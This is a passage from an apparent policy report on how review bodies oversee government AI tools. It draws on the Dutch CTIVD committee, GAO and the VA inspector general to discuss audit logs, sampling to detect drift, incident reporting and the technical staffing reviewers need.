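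Another complaint is that tests are artificial. The volunteers in London knew that they were taking part, and testers had asked them not to look down at their phones. Someone who wants to avoid the police will behave differently, so the 89 per cent recognition rate is probably higher than the software would achieve in real use. The complaint is less convincing when the results are bad. The Cognitec program made many false matches with clear photographs and a small database, and poor photographs and a database a hundred times larger would be unlikely to help. In artificial tests, the tester also knows the right answer, which the French committee often did not. Where the difference from real use matters, reviewers can add a field test like the one in Essex.

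Security is the most serious objection to sharing test material with reviewers. A database of faces is valuable to thieves, and an enemy could use the results of a weapons test to learn where the weapon fails. As with trade secrets, the remedy is to control who sees the material and what they publish. The Pentagon's office has worked with classified results for decades.

The British case suggests a workable way to divide disclosure between the public and the regulator. The laboratory published its results at every threshold, but the Home Office and the police chiefs declined to disclose which threshold police used. Without that number, nobody outside the police can tell which of the laboratory's results apply. Even if the secrecy protects investigations, which is doubtful, the regulator can receive the number in confidence.

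## How can reviewers keep watching a tool after it is in use?

A test covers one version of a tool and one set of cases. Once staff rely on the tool, reviewers need regular information from the agency and ways to check that information themselves. They can use seven main methods.

| Instrument | What reviewers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required notifications | That a listed event has happened, such as a new use or a deletion | The agency has to recognise the event and report it |
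| Scheduled meetings | Plans and problems that nobody has written down yet | Managers choose what to mention |
| Random sampling of cases | Roughly how often the tool or its users go wrong | Small samples miss rare errors |
| Log analysis | What users and the tool did | The system may not have stored the detail that matters |
| Incident reports | Failures that staff noticed | Staff may not connect a failure with the tool |
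| Complaints | Harm as the affected people see it | People may not know that a tool was involved |
| Trigger events | When to repeat a test or an assessment | Many small changes can add up without any one of them counting |

Reviewers need several of these methods at once. For example, a manager may mention a planned change months before it happens, but reviewers have to check a sample of cases to learn whether the change made the tool worse.

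### How the Dutch committee works

The Dutch intelligence review committee, CTIVD, is one of the fullest working examples of continuing oversight. It reviews the civilian intelligence service, AIVD, and its military counterpart, MIVD. CTIVD judges whether the services act lawfully and leaves their effectiveness to ministers, parliament and the Netherlands Court of Audit. An AI tool could therefore pass CTIVD's review and still produce little useful intelligence. Lawfulness and effectiveness overlap somewhat, because Dutch law requires the services to process data carefully, which CTIVD takes to include keeping it accurate and up to date.

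CTIVD has direct access to all relevant information and systems of the two services, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The committee's staff often search the systems themselves for policies, recorded communications and other documents, then ask the services' employees to explain what they found. Employees must answer, under oath if necessary. CTIVD can also hire outside experts and enter any premises, although it needs the resident's consent to enter a home.

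Some of CTIVD's investigations have no planned end date and need not lead to a report. It continued four of these in 2025:

- The investigation of data management and IT infrastructure began in September 2023. It covers automated data analysis, access rights and the development of software, among other things. Every quarter, CTIVD meets the chief information officers of both services to discuss progress and findings.
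- The investigation of unknown vulnerabilities concerns software flaws that have not yet come to light. When a service finds one, it must weigh the benefit of reporting it against the benefit of keeping it secret for a time, with reporting as the default. At least twice a year, CTIVD takes a sample from the services' systems to check how they made this choice.
- The investigation of internal controls looks at how the services manage risk and check their own compliance.
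- The investigation of digital security covers the services' help to other organisations against cyberattacks. CTIVD examines the part that involves special parts of the state every year, and does not report on it publicly.

In December 2025 CTIVD announced another, on the interception of communications in bulk.

Sampling twice a year suits decisions about vulnerabilities because a reviewer can read the full reasons for each one. It would work less well for an AI tool that scores thousands of people a day. A reviewer who read ten of those scores might notice a strange one but could not estimate how often the tool was wrong.

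CTIVD also receives notifications, some required by law and others agreed with the services, such as reports of compliance incidents. How well this works seems to depend on whether the two sides have settled the procedure. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), its report number 84, covers bulk datasets, which are large collections of personal data mostly about people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will. A minister has to decide how widely staff may use each dataset, and the service must then notify CTIVD. Fewer than 5 per cent of these notifications took more than eight days. The services must also notify CTIVD when they destroy certain datasets, but there was no set procedure for this, and they did not always do so unprompted. They have since agreed a procedure.

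Much of CTIVD's other oversight work consists of talking with the services. It has invested more in this dialogue in recent years so that it can raise a risk before a service breaks the law, and it helps train the services' new staff. Preventing a violation is better than criticising it in a report two years later. But a committee that has commented on a system's design may find it harder to condemn the system afterwards, and INTOSAI warns auditors about this kind of closeness. Sampling gives CTIVD some protection, because the sampled cases can show that what everyone agreed in a meeting was wrong.

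### How routine oversight led to a study of AI

The quarterly meetings and other work on data management led CTIVD to open a separate exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis, which it announced at the end of September 2025. CTIVD wanted an overall picture of the services' use of these techniques and the risks these techniques posed to people's rights, so that it could decide whether to investigate the lawfulness of particular uses.

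CTIVD published the study's findings on 21 September 2026, about a year later. According to its *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), the announcement of report 86, both services were developing and using AI faster than they were putting rules, safeguards and staff knowledge in place. They had taken some steps, but they had neither central direction nor a central overview of their AI systems. CTIVD had warned in 2020 that the services were having trouble turning law and policy into daily practice, and it concluded that they still hadn't managed it. It is now discussing with them how they will report their progress and by when they will take the necessary steps.

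These findings show why it can be worthwhile to monitor an agency's data systems as a whole. A reviewer who had examined one model at a time might have found each team's paperwork adequate and never noticed that nobody had a list of the models. The findings do not establish that any particular AI tool broke the law.

The lack of a good overview also makes it hard for CTIVD to judge whether the services follow the rules, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS quoted in *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*, an article on the opinion site Joop. Direct access does not remove this difficulty, because a reviewer still has to know where to look. For example, during the investigation for Report 84, it emerged that MIVD was storing data from bulk datasets that nobody was managing and that had no valid end date. MIVD destroyed the data, but CTIVD could not establish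 which datasets it had come from.

An AI use case inventory would therefore help CTIVD as much as it helps GAO, even though CTIVD can search the systems and GAO normally can't. Until the services have one, CTIVD could monitor their efforts without repeating the whole study. It did this when both services were improving how they looked after the mental health of their agents, the people they use to gather information. CTIVD set criteria and followed the services' own programmes, then ended the monitoring in November 2025 after concluding that both met the criteria. Monitoring takes a review body much less work than a full investigation, but it depends on the agency having a serious plan to follow.

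### Replacing prior approval with continuing oversight

Under the Dutch intelligence act of 2017, an independent board called TIB checks in advance whether the services may lawfully use many of their most intrusive powers. The Temporary Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024 and expires after four years, replaced some of these checks with binding oversight by CTIVD while an operation is under way. The government wanted the services to react faster to countries with offensive cyber programmes, especially Russia and China.

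For example, in investigations under the Temporary Act, a service needs only its head's approval, not TIB's, to explore a computer system it may want to hack. CTIVD can intervene afterwards. If a target starts using another phone number or device, the service can add it to a running operation without submitting a new request. When CTIVD finds that the services have used one of these powers unlawfully, it can order them to stop, to destroy the data, or both. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. CTIVD regards a binding ruling as a last resort and had not issued one by December 2025.

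The Act also changed how long the services can use bulk datasets obtained through special powers such as hacking. The old rules required them to assess the data for relevance within 18 months and destroy whatever was irrelevant. They can now use a whole dataset for 18 months and then ask the minister for one-year extensions, as many times as necessary. CTIVD reviews each extension. Unlike the rules on hacking, this part of the Act applies to all the services' investigations.

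The new system started slowly because CTIVD lacked offices and staff. In 2022 the government had promised it ten extra full-time posts and office space for them, but the committee could not move into its second location until April 2025. Rijkaart and Brekelmans's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), the responsible ministers' review of the Act, reports that, with one exception, CTIVD was ready to oversee the Act's full application from 1 October 2025, 15 months after the Act took effect.

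The only part of the Act that had not started was automated analysis of data from bulk interception, which was also the part closest to AI. This analysis uses metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, to identify people or organisations. CTIVD and TIB disagreed with the services about the scope of an existing provision on such analysis. The services decided, in consultation with CTIVD, not to use the new power for the time being.

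TIB had required that CTIVD be able to oversee the operations in the requests TIB assessed. As a result, until CTIVD was ready, the services could use several of the new powers only in a few trial cases or not at all. The services understandably found this frustrating, but the requirement seems right to methodical reviewers and sceptical legislators, because when a law replaces an advance check with one during use, the second check has to exist before the first is removed. The delay also meant that Rijkaart and Brekelmans could not say whether the Act had achieved its aims.

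Critics think the Act loosened controls too much. Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), a briefing for parliament from a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, objects that the Act drops TIB's check on this automated analysis and loosens several limits on keeping bulk data, just as AI makes both the analysis and the storage more intrusive. By the time CTIVD finds a violation, the services have already invaded someone's privacy. The institute also doubts that later oversight saves work, because TIB receives a request that describes what a service wants to do, whereas CTIVD has to search for what went wrong. Prior approval could also be faster, since TIB already has an urgent procedure and has attributed many refusals to carelessness in the requests.

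CTIVD defended the general direction in a letter to parliament attached to the ministers' review. The committee argued that operations now change too quickly for advance approval to cover everything, and that a yearly decision on each dataset can fit the circumstances better than one fixed limit. But in return, it insisted that its rulings be binding.

Whether prior approval or continuing oversight works better probably depends on the kind of harm. Continuing oversight can catch a tool that changes after approval, but it can't restore privacy that people have already lost. Prior approval therefore makes most sense for deciding whether to analyse a whole population's communications at all, and continuing oversight for checking how the analysis then works.

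### What the logs could not show

Report 84, which CTIVD adopted in June 2026, also examined the logs of who had used bulk datasets. The services divide these datasets into three levels of access. For the two stricter levels, staff normally need a permission that covers their whole team and lasts at most 12 months. At the strictest level, a manager must also approve the details staff search for, such as a phone number.

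CTIVD found several cases in which employees had access to restricted data they weren't entitled to see, or kept access after their entitlement had ended. The services had discovered and reported most of these cases themselves. That is encouraging, but a weakness in the logs makes it impossible to know how many other cases there were.

The logs showed who had queried which data, which CTIVD considered adequate for investigating a leak. But they often could not show whether the person making a query was authorised at the time. Access rules sometimes changed and employees moved between departments, so a reviewer could not always reconstruct which rules and rights had applied on a given day. The logs also did not distinguish between seeing data in a search result and going on to use it. CTIVD called the logging careless as a safeguard against unauthorised use and recommended improving it.

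Suppose a team's permission expires on 28 February and the service renews it on 10 March. An analyst in the team searches the dataset on 3 March. In June, a reviewer finds the search in the log, looks up the team and sees a valid permission. Unless the system has kept the dates of the old permission, the reviewer cannot tell that the analyst searched without one.

The weakness also affects CTIVD's more favourable findings. In a case study of selected datasets, CTIVD used the logs and other evidence to check how staff had worked with the data, and found no irregular use and no sign of improper algorithms. This is good evidence against strange patterns, such as one employee running thousands of searches at night, but weaker evidence that everyone who searched was entitled to, because the logs could not reliably show who was.

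In answers to parliament on 26 August 2026, interior minister Heerma and the defence minister accepted the criticism and promised to extend the logging (Heerma, 2026). The services are also building an application that will allow access to data only while the permission is in force. In the invented case, it would have blocked the search on 3 March. The ministers warned that changing the IT systems would take considerable time and effort, and gave no completion date.

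Report 84 also found that some departments used bulk datasets to support the services' work without applying the rules on access and retention. It called this unlawful, although only a limited number of staff could access the data. It gives improving models or applications as an example of such support. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom concluded in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* that the services appear to be training their own AI on the public's data. This is plausible, but "models" need not mean AI. A log of the purpose of each use would help show whether the data was used to train AI.

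### What a usable log records

One can work out what a log needs by starting from the questions that a reviewer will ask months later.

| Question | What the log has to record |
|---|---|
| Who did it? | A personal account, or for an automated task, the task and the person responsible for it |
| When, and with which data? | The time, the dataset, and the search term or record number |
| Was the person entitled to do it? | The permission and its start and end dates, the person's team and role at that moment, and the version of the access rules |
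| Why? | The case or investigation number |
| What did the tool do? | The model version, settings such as the threshold, the input and the output |
| What happened next? | Whether the user only viewed the output, or also exported it, acted on it or overrode it |
| Is anything missing? | Numbered entries, stored where neither users nor the tool's administrators can change them |

CTIVD found the information in the third row lacking. An agency can provide this information in two ways. It can copy the user's rights into every log entry, which makes the reviewer's job easy but takes up more storage. Or it can keep a dated history of all permissions, roles and rules, which a reviewer can match with the log. With either method, a computer can compare every search with the rights in force and list the mismatches each day, so reviewers don't have to depend on a sample to find unauthorised access.

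The rows on the tool's output and what followed matter most for AI. If a log contains a risk score but not the model version, a reviewer can't tell whether a sudden rise in high scores came from a change in the people being scored or from an update to the model. If the log doesn't record whether the caseworker followed the score, the reviewer can't use it to tell whether human oversight is real.

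A detailed log creates a privacy risk because it is another collection of sensitive data. An agency can reduce the risk by storing a reference to each record instead of a copy, but if the agency later destroys the record, as the law may require, nobody can repeat the tool's calculation. A reasonable compromise is to keep full copies for a small random sample of cases, under strict access rules, until reviewers have examined them. The agency should keep the rest of the log for longer than the usual interval between reviews.

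### Noticing drift

Logs show what a tool did, but usually not whether it was right. To detect drift, someone has to check a sample of cases every month and count the errors.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool to read incomes from payslips and accepts an error rate of 2 per cent. Each month, reviewers choose 500 cases at random and have people read the payslips without seeing the tool's answers. If the tool still works as well as it did at launch, they should find about 500 × 0.02 = 10 errors. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1. The reviewers raise an alarm at 20 errors, which is about three standard deviations above the expected 10.

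| True error rate | Errors expected in a month | Chance of an alarm in one month | Chance of an alarm within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 3% | 15 | 12% | 32% |
| 4% | 20 | 53% | 90% |
| 6% | 30 | 98% | Over 99% |

If the error rate doubles to 4 per cent, the alarm has roughly a 50 per cent chance of going off in any month and about a 90 per cent chance of going off within three months. A single tool would produce a false alarm only about once in 27 years, but an oversight body watching 100 such tools would get one about every three months.

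The reviewers could lower the alarm threshold to 17 errors. They would then catch a doubling in about 78 per cent of months, but each tool would give a false alarm about once every three years. The better threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If somebody just spends an afternoon looking at the errors, false alarms do little harm. If an alarm means suspending payments or switching off the tool, a threshold of 20 may be more sensible.

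Smaller changes are harder to catch. If the error rate rises to 3 per cent, the tool makes 50 per cent more errors, yet there is about a one in five chance that the alarm will not go off at all in a year. Reviewers can improve their chances by also checking the total over three months. They would expect 30 errors in 1,500 cases, and an alarm set at 47 would detect a rise to 3 per cent about 40 per cent of the time. Three separate monthly checks would detect it only 32 per cent of the time and would give more false alarms.

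An overall error rate can also hide serious trouble in a small group. Suppose 25 of the 500 payslips each month come from seasonal workers, and an employer's new form raises the error rate on their payslips from 2 to 10 per cent. The expected number of errors across all 500 rises only from 10 to 12, and the alarm goes off in about one month in fifty. To protect such a group, reviewers have to sample more of its cases and count its errors separately.

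If each payslip takes ten minutes to check, checking 500 a month takes about 83 hours. That is a lot for a minor tool but not for one that determines people's income. The agency's own staff can do most of the checking as long as the oversight body chooses the cases after the month has ended and rechecks some of them. If the agency chose the cases, or knew in advance which ones reviewers would examine, it could take special care over them.

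When an alarm goes off, the tool may have changed, employers may have redesigned their payslips, or the checkers may have become stricter. Reviewers can tell these apart by running the tool again on old cases with known answers. If it still gets them right, the tool has probably not changed, and the next step is to look at the new payslips.

### Incident reports and complaints

A random sample of 500 cases will probably miss an error that happens once in 10,000, even if that error could kill someone. Reviewers therefore depend on people to notice rare and serious failures.

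The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public health system, lets clinical staff use general-purpose chatbots with patient information. In a preliminary memorandum in January 2026, the department's inspector general warned that the health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools, and so had no good way to detect patterns and make the tools safer. The officials in charge of AI had also not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre when they authorised the chatbots for clinical use. The memorandum did not establish that a chatbot had harmed a patient, but such harm would be difficult to find without a formal way to track risks.

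This can happen when an incident form has no category for AI. Suppose a chatbot sometimes leaves drug allergies out of its summaries of patients' records. Over a year, staff at forty hospitals report sixty such omissions, some as documentation errors, others as medication errors, and a few as communication problems. Each hospital sees one or two unremarkable mistakes and reminds its staff to be careful. A central reviewer who searches for the chatbot's name finds only the reports that mention it, and many of the staff who filed reports won't have known that a chatbot wrote the summary.

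It would help if the form also asked whether software generated or changed any text, score or recommendation involved in the incident. The form should allow "don't know" as an answer and ask for the tool's name and, if possible, its version. Reviewers also need to know how often staff use the tool, since sixty omissions in 10,000 summaries would be much more worrying than sixty in ten million. They should expect the number of reports to rise when the question first appears, because staff will report incidents they previously filed elsewhere.

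The Dutch services have had a reporting system for compliance incidents since April 2023. According to Heerma, the services and CTIVD jointly wrote a protocol that sets out how to handle an incident and whom to inform and when. CTIVD oversees both the system and the incidents reported through it. This oversight is important because an agency that reports no incidents may have excellent controls or may not be looking for them.

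Complaints can reach reviewers even when an agency's staff see nothing wrong. A surge of complaints led Australia's Ombudsman to investigate Robodebt. But people can complain only about what they know. Unlike someone whose benefits stop, a person whom an intelligence service's software has wrongly linked to a suspect may never find out. Dutch law addresses a small part of this problem by requiring the minister, in principle, to examine after five years whether the services can tell people that they were the target of certain special powers. CTIVD's complaints department also handles reports of suspected wrongdoing from the services' current and former employees, who are better placed than the public to notice a faulty tool.

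### When to start a fresh review

Some changes should prompt a new review even if there has been no alarm or complaint. The most important are a new model version, a new purpose and a new population.

When an agency installs a new version of a tool, reviewers can run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one. Comparing only overall accuracy can miss new errors. Both versions might get 950 of 1,000 cases right, while 30 of the new version's 50 errors are in cases the old version got right. The people in those 30 cases are worse off, and they may have something in common.

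When an agency uses a tool for a new purpose, it should carry out a new impact assessment as well as a new test, because it may need a different legal basis and a mistake may have different consequences. If a tool that reads payslips to save typing begins to select people for fraud investigations, an error that a clerk used to correct in seconds could lead to an interview. When an agency extends a tool to a new population, it should start by testing the tool on a sample of that group. A tool that works well for employees may fail for self-employed people, who have no payslips.

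An oversight body can ask the agency for a monthly list of all changes, with a line on each, and choose a few to examine, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agency to decide which changes are significant. For a vendor's product, reviewers can also ask the agency to submit the same fifty test cases every week. If an ordinary scoring model's answers to those cases suddenly differ, the vendor has probably changed something, even if it hasn't told anyone.

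Finally, a tool may change so gradually that no single change triggers a review. CTIVD met a similar problem with bulk datasets that the services regularly add to or overwrite. If the time limit depended on the age of the data, new data might keep it from ever running out. CTIVD and the services agreed to use the age of the dataset as a whole. A dataset obtained through special powers therefore needs a new decision after 18 months, however recent its contents are. The same rule would work for a model that an agency retrains every few weeks. The agency would have to justify the tool again on a fixed date, even if the current version was only a few days old.

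## What technical skills do reviewers need, and how can they get them?

An oversight body can work out which specialists it needs by dividing a review into tasks. Counting a tool's errors again, rerunning its tests and comparing its logs with staff permissions take different kinds of expertise, and few people have all of them.

| Task | Skill | A question this specialist would ask |
|---|---|---|
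| Reading a test report | Statistics | Did the tester include enough cases from each group to support the claim? |
| Rerunning a test | Machine learning and programming | Does the same version give the same answers, and if not, why? |
| Tracing the data | Data engineering | What did this field mean in the database it came from? |
| Examining logs and access rights | Security | Could someone have changed the tool or the log unnoticed? |
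| Judging legality | Law | May the agency use this data for this purpose? |
| Judging effects on decisions | Knowledge of the field and of how people use tools | What do staff do when the tool's answer surprises them? |

One person can sometimes cover several of these skills, and a review of documents alone may need only two or three people. But a team that lacks one of the skills can miss a serious fault, even if it does everything else well.

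Suppose a tool scores 40,000 housing claimants for the risk of a mistaken claim. One of its inputs is the number of months since the person last moved, because people often make mistakes in their claims after a move. When the agency replaced its database, the moving dates of 6,000 long-standing tenants did not transfer, and the new system stored a zero for each. The tool therefore treats these tenants as having just moved. It flags 600 of them (10 per cent) for checks. With the right dates, it would have flagged 240 (4 per cent).

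A review team has every skill in the table except data engineering. The programmer reruns the agency's test and gets the same answers, because the test data contains the same zeros. The lawyer confirms that the agency may use moving dates, and the security specialist finds no unauthorised changes. The statistician sees good overall accuracy, since 360 unnecessary flags among 40,000 claimants lower it by at most 0.9 percentage points. A data engineer would have followed the field back to the old database and asked why 15 per cent of claimants had apparently moved in the same month. (An experienced caseworker might also have noticed, after several pensioners denied having moved at all.)

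Of the skills reviewers need, technical teams are perhaps most likely to undervalue knowledge of the field. In June 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs followed up the January memorandum on chatbots with a full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026). It describes 135 prompts that the department's staff had shared with one another, 79 of them clinical. Staff mostly wanted the chatbots to draft clinical notes or summarise a patient's care.

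The department already classed a specialised note-taking tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, so it required testing before launch and human oversight. It did not class the chatbots that way, and its leaders compared them to search engines. Anyone who has worked on a ward knows that a draft note from either kind of tool can end up in the record the next doctor relies on. That is easy to miss if one looks only at the technology, because the chatbots are general-purpose products. The office that carried out the review, which is headed by a physician, recommended evaluating the chatbots as high-impact too, and the head of the department's health system agreed.

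### Permanent technical staff

GAO's science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019, the year it was set up, to a projected 175 in 2025, and its members held 42 PhDs, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Their fields include microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering, so the number who can examine an AI model is well below 175. GAO's Innovation Lab, which builds data tools and gives hands-on help with reports on AI, had a staff of 15. MeriTalk reported that Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, told Congress the lab included people who had developed AI models in the private sector.

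Permanent specialists are available as soon as a question arises, and they remember what they found last time. In July 2024 GAO's experts commented on a draft AI bill in less than 24 hours, too little time for an office to find and hire a consultant first. GAO also pairs its specialists with policy analysts who know how federal programmes work. But Congress takes up part of the specialists' time. In 2023 and 2024 they gave its members and committees technical advice on AI more than 67 times.

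Reviewers with technical skills are also expensive. Based on the 2026 figures in Brown's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), testimony by GAO's acting head, staff costs average about $221,000 per full-time post. At that average, a team of 175 would cost about $39 million a year, and experienced AI specialists probably cost more. Assuming 220 working days a year, a day of one employee's time costs about $1,000, so a review that takes 120 specialist days would cost about $120,000. That is a lot for a minor chatbot, but not for a tool that helps decide thousands of people's benefits.

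A permanent unit can also shrink. GAO's budget has been flat since 2024, while pay and health insurance have become more expensive. It asked Congress for 5.9 per cent more money for the 2027 fiscal year, but even with that increase it planned to drop from 3,353 full-time posts to 3,210. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reported that GAO's Information Technology Group had lost "a fair number of resources", in Brown's words. The group appears mainly to look after GAO's own systems, so its losses may not reduce the number of people who audit AI. They could still slow the auditors down, since rerunning an agency's model requires a secure computer.

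Job titles are a poor guide to what an office can do. By December 2025, the organisation chart of the health department's inspector general included a chief technology officer, a chief data officer and a chief AI officer (HHS OIG, 2025). The chart doesn't show whether anyone in the office can rerun a model, or whether the chief AI officer mainly manages the office's own use of AI.

### Panels, consultants and secondments

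An oversight body that can't afford a technical unit can appoint a standing advisory panel. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees how intelligence agencies, police and other public bodies use surveillance powers. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the commissioner to have a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises on how changing technology affects the use of these powers and how to use them while intruding less on people's privacy.

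A panel costs little and can bring in senior scientists who would never take a full-time job as an inspector. If six members each gave 20 days a year, the commissioner would pay for 120 days, slightly more than half of a full-time post. That is enough time to explain why a new technique is more intrusive than it looks, but not to trace data through an agency's systems. The panel also advises ministers, who authorise some of the surveillance that the commissioner's office reviews, so its members need to be careful when the commissioner asks about something they have already advised a minister on.

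GAO has a similar group, the Polaris Council, whose members advise it on science and technology issues facing Congress. GAO also consults experts for particular projects, including 280 for 19 of its technology assessments, or about 15 for each (GAO, 2022). These assessments describe a technology in general and set out options for policymakers. Fifteen people with different views are useful for that, but fewer people with more time would be better for examining one agency's model.

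Hiring a consultant for a specific task makes sense when an oversight body rarely needs a skill. If a consultant charges $2,000 a day (an invented but plausible rate), a permanent employee at GAO's average cost becomes cheaper once the body needs the skill for more than about 110 days a year. Continuing oversight is another reason to hire an employee, because a new consultant each year has to learn the tool from the beginning. The body also needs at least one person on staff who can tell a good technical report from a bad one, because otherwise it has to trust the consultant instead of the agency.

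In a secondment, an organisation lends an employee for a fixed period. US federal bodies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually for up to two years, extendable to four. The two sides negotiate who pays the salary, so the oversight body may pay all, some or none of it. Secondees bring recent knowledge and can train their colleagues. But they leave soon after learning how the agency works, and they may be reluctant to criticise an agency that funds research at their university.

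### Shared guides and training

Audit offices can save one another a lot of work by sharing their methods. The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a free guide for public auditors first published in 2020. It covers project management, data, model development, the model's use in practice, and evaluation, and includes a spreadsheet of audit questions.

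The guide also gives a sensible minimum for skills. An auditor who understands the general principles of machine learning can do a basic audit by reading documentation. Auditors who want to test a model themselves need to understand common programming languages and how developers build models. They may also need some knowledge of cloud services, because many agencies run their models on them. An office without programmers can therefore start by auditing documentation, provided it doesn't present the result as proof that the tool works.

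A guide can prompt an auditor to ask whether the training data represents the people affected, but the auditor still has to judge whether the answer is convincing. Guides also become outdated quickly. The five offices first published their guide two years before ChatGPT launched, and the guide's methods are better suited to models that score or classify cases than to chatbots that answer open questions.

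General training can help more staff recognise when they need a specialist, such as a data engineer, while there is still time to bring one into the review. A few days of training won't make them specialists themselves. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), GAO promises to give all its staff a basic knowledge of AI, including how to audit agencies' use of it, and it is still developing the courses. Since 2023 GAO has also had a community of practice, an internal group whose members share what they learn and work together on audits involving AI.

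### How small an oversight body's technical staff can be

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes across the executive branch. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, and Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* notes that the board identified only one of them as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had $214.9 million, though that office covers a broader range of issues within a single department.

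The board has five seats, and only the chair works full-time. It had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments since its creation in 2007. More technical staff would not have fully fixed this slow pace, because the board often had too few members to operate and later lost most of those it had. But a single technologist can't cover statistics, programming, data engineering and security. Nobody else on staff can check that person's technical work, and if they resign, the board has no technologist until it finds another.

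At GAO's average staff cost, four more technologists would have cost the board about $900,000 a year, or 7 per cent of its 2023 budget. The board might have found it harder to recruit them than to pay for them. Just Security argues that Congress should let an oversight body for national security AI offer technical experts higher salaries, as agencies can, and set up an outside expert committee to advise it. Homeland Security, whose counterterrorism work the board reviews, had announced that it would use that flexibility to hire a 50-person "AI Corps".

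### When the agency loses its experts

Reviewers also need people at the agency who can answer their questions. GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, full-time or as part of their duties, between January and May 2025. They made up about 10 per cent of the unit's staff, and most had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The team that governed AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors. A separate technology team lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI uses.

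The IRS could not easily replace these people because it was under an indefinite hiring freeze, and a government-wide rule allowed agencies to hire only one employee for every four who left. The IRS took back some of those it had dismissed, but others had found new jobs, and managers moved some of the remaining AI staff to other work. The agency had not identified which AI skills it needed or planned how to fill the gaps. Officials expected to rely on training the staff they still had, but training can't quickly replace someone who spent years building a model. The IRS agreed to GAO's recommendation that it identify the gaps and draw up a plan.

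These losses make outside oversight both more necessary and harder. GAO warned that the IRS might deploy AI without enough people to ensure that staff used it responsibly. Such an agency will probably run fewer tests of its own, so reviewers will have fewer results to check and must do more of the testing themselves. IRS officials also expected smaller enforcement teams to do fewer tax audits, which would leave less data for training and updating models. Reviewers would also have less data for testing models that select returns for audit, because they can compare a model's selections with the results of completed audits.

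### Experts with ties to the agency or the vendor

A former IRS data scientist could be a very good hire for an oversight body. They know which tests their team skipped and which data nobody trusted. They may also want to defend a model they built, or to get back at the managers who dismissed them.

People from vendors present similar problems. An engineer who still holds shares in the company gains from a favourable report, and one who hopes to return may not want to offend a future employer. An expert from a competing company has an interest in an unfavourable report. Academics can also have conflicts of interest, since a vendor may fund their laboratory or give it free computing time.

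In a small field such as facial recognition, a simple ban on anyone with a connection could exclude most of the people who understand the technology. The first chair of the UK's Technology Advisory Panel, the statistician Bernard Silverman, had been the Home Office's chief scientific adviser until 2017. Appointing people with such experience helps a panel understand how a ministry makes technical decisions, but they should stay out of any review of work on which they advised the ministry.

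An oversight body can make the rules stricter as an expert's influence over the conclusions increases. People who decide what a report will conclude should have no financial interest in the tool and should not have built, sold or approved it. Someone who did build it can still explain to the reviewers how it works, in the same way that they would interview any other witness. For experts between these two positions, the body can require a full declaration of interests, exclude them from their former employer's tools for two or three years, and ask someone without ties to check their main findings. It should also publish the declarations, so that readers can judge for themselves. (Experts who work on classified tools need vetting too, but a security clearance does not remove a conflict of interest.)

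Repeating a reviewer's tests offers further protection. If a former vendor employee reports that a model gets 91 per cent of cases right, a colleague can run the same cases and check the figure. A judgement such as "the remaining errors are minor" is much harder to check, so the body should leave such judgements to people without ties to the vendor.

### AI tools in the reviewers' own work

Oversight bodies have also begun to use AI to make up for staff shortages. Brown told the Senate that GAO would use more AI in its audits and operations as its workforce shrank. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026) lists its existing tools, including one that searches the audits of organisations that receive federal money and predicts risk areas, and another that groups public comments by theme.

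The Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) has gone further by using a chatbot to review inspection evidence. In September 2025, VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) described tools that transcribe and summarise recorded interviews and meetings. A year later, Graham reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (2026) that the office had been using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and inspectors' physical observations.

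Suppose inspectors give a chatbot 60 interview transcripts from a hospital and ask for the main safety concerns. Nine nurses mention in passing, each in different words, that night staff silence a certain alarm. The chatbot connects the nine remarks, which a tired inspector reading the transcripts over two weeks might have missed. But it leaves out a dangerous dosing error because only one pharmacist mentioned it. The inspectors could catch an invented quotation by searching the transcripts for it, but they can't search for the pharmacist's remark because they don't know it exists.

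A colleague can check for omissions by reading ten randomly chosen transcripts, listing the important points before seeing the chatbot's summary, and then comparing the two. Even if the summary contains all of, say, 100 listed points, the omission rate could be up to about 3 per cent by the 3/n rule. Inspectors therefore still have to read the most important interviews.

Three months before Graham's article, the same inspector general had criticised the clinical use of two chatbots, including Copilot Chat. Its own use of Copilot Chat isn't necessarily inconsistent with that criticism, because an error in an inspector's notes is less immediately dangerous than one in a patient's record. The inspector general also has its own approval process, with testing and monitoring designed for each use, and it tests tools on public data before authorised staff use them on the department's data. This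 protects privacy well, but public documents may be much tidier than a transcript in which two people interrupt each other. Testing the tools on a few old inspections with known findings would reveal more.

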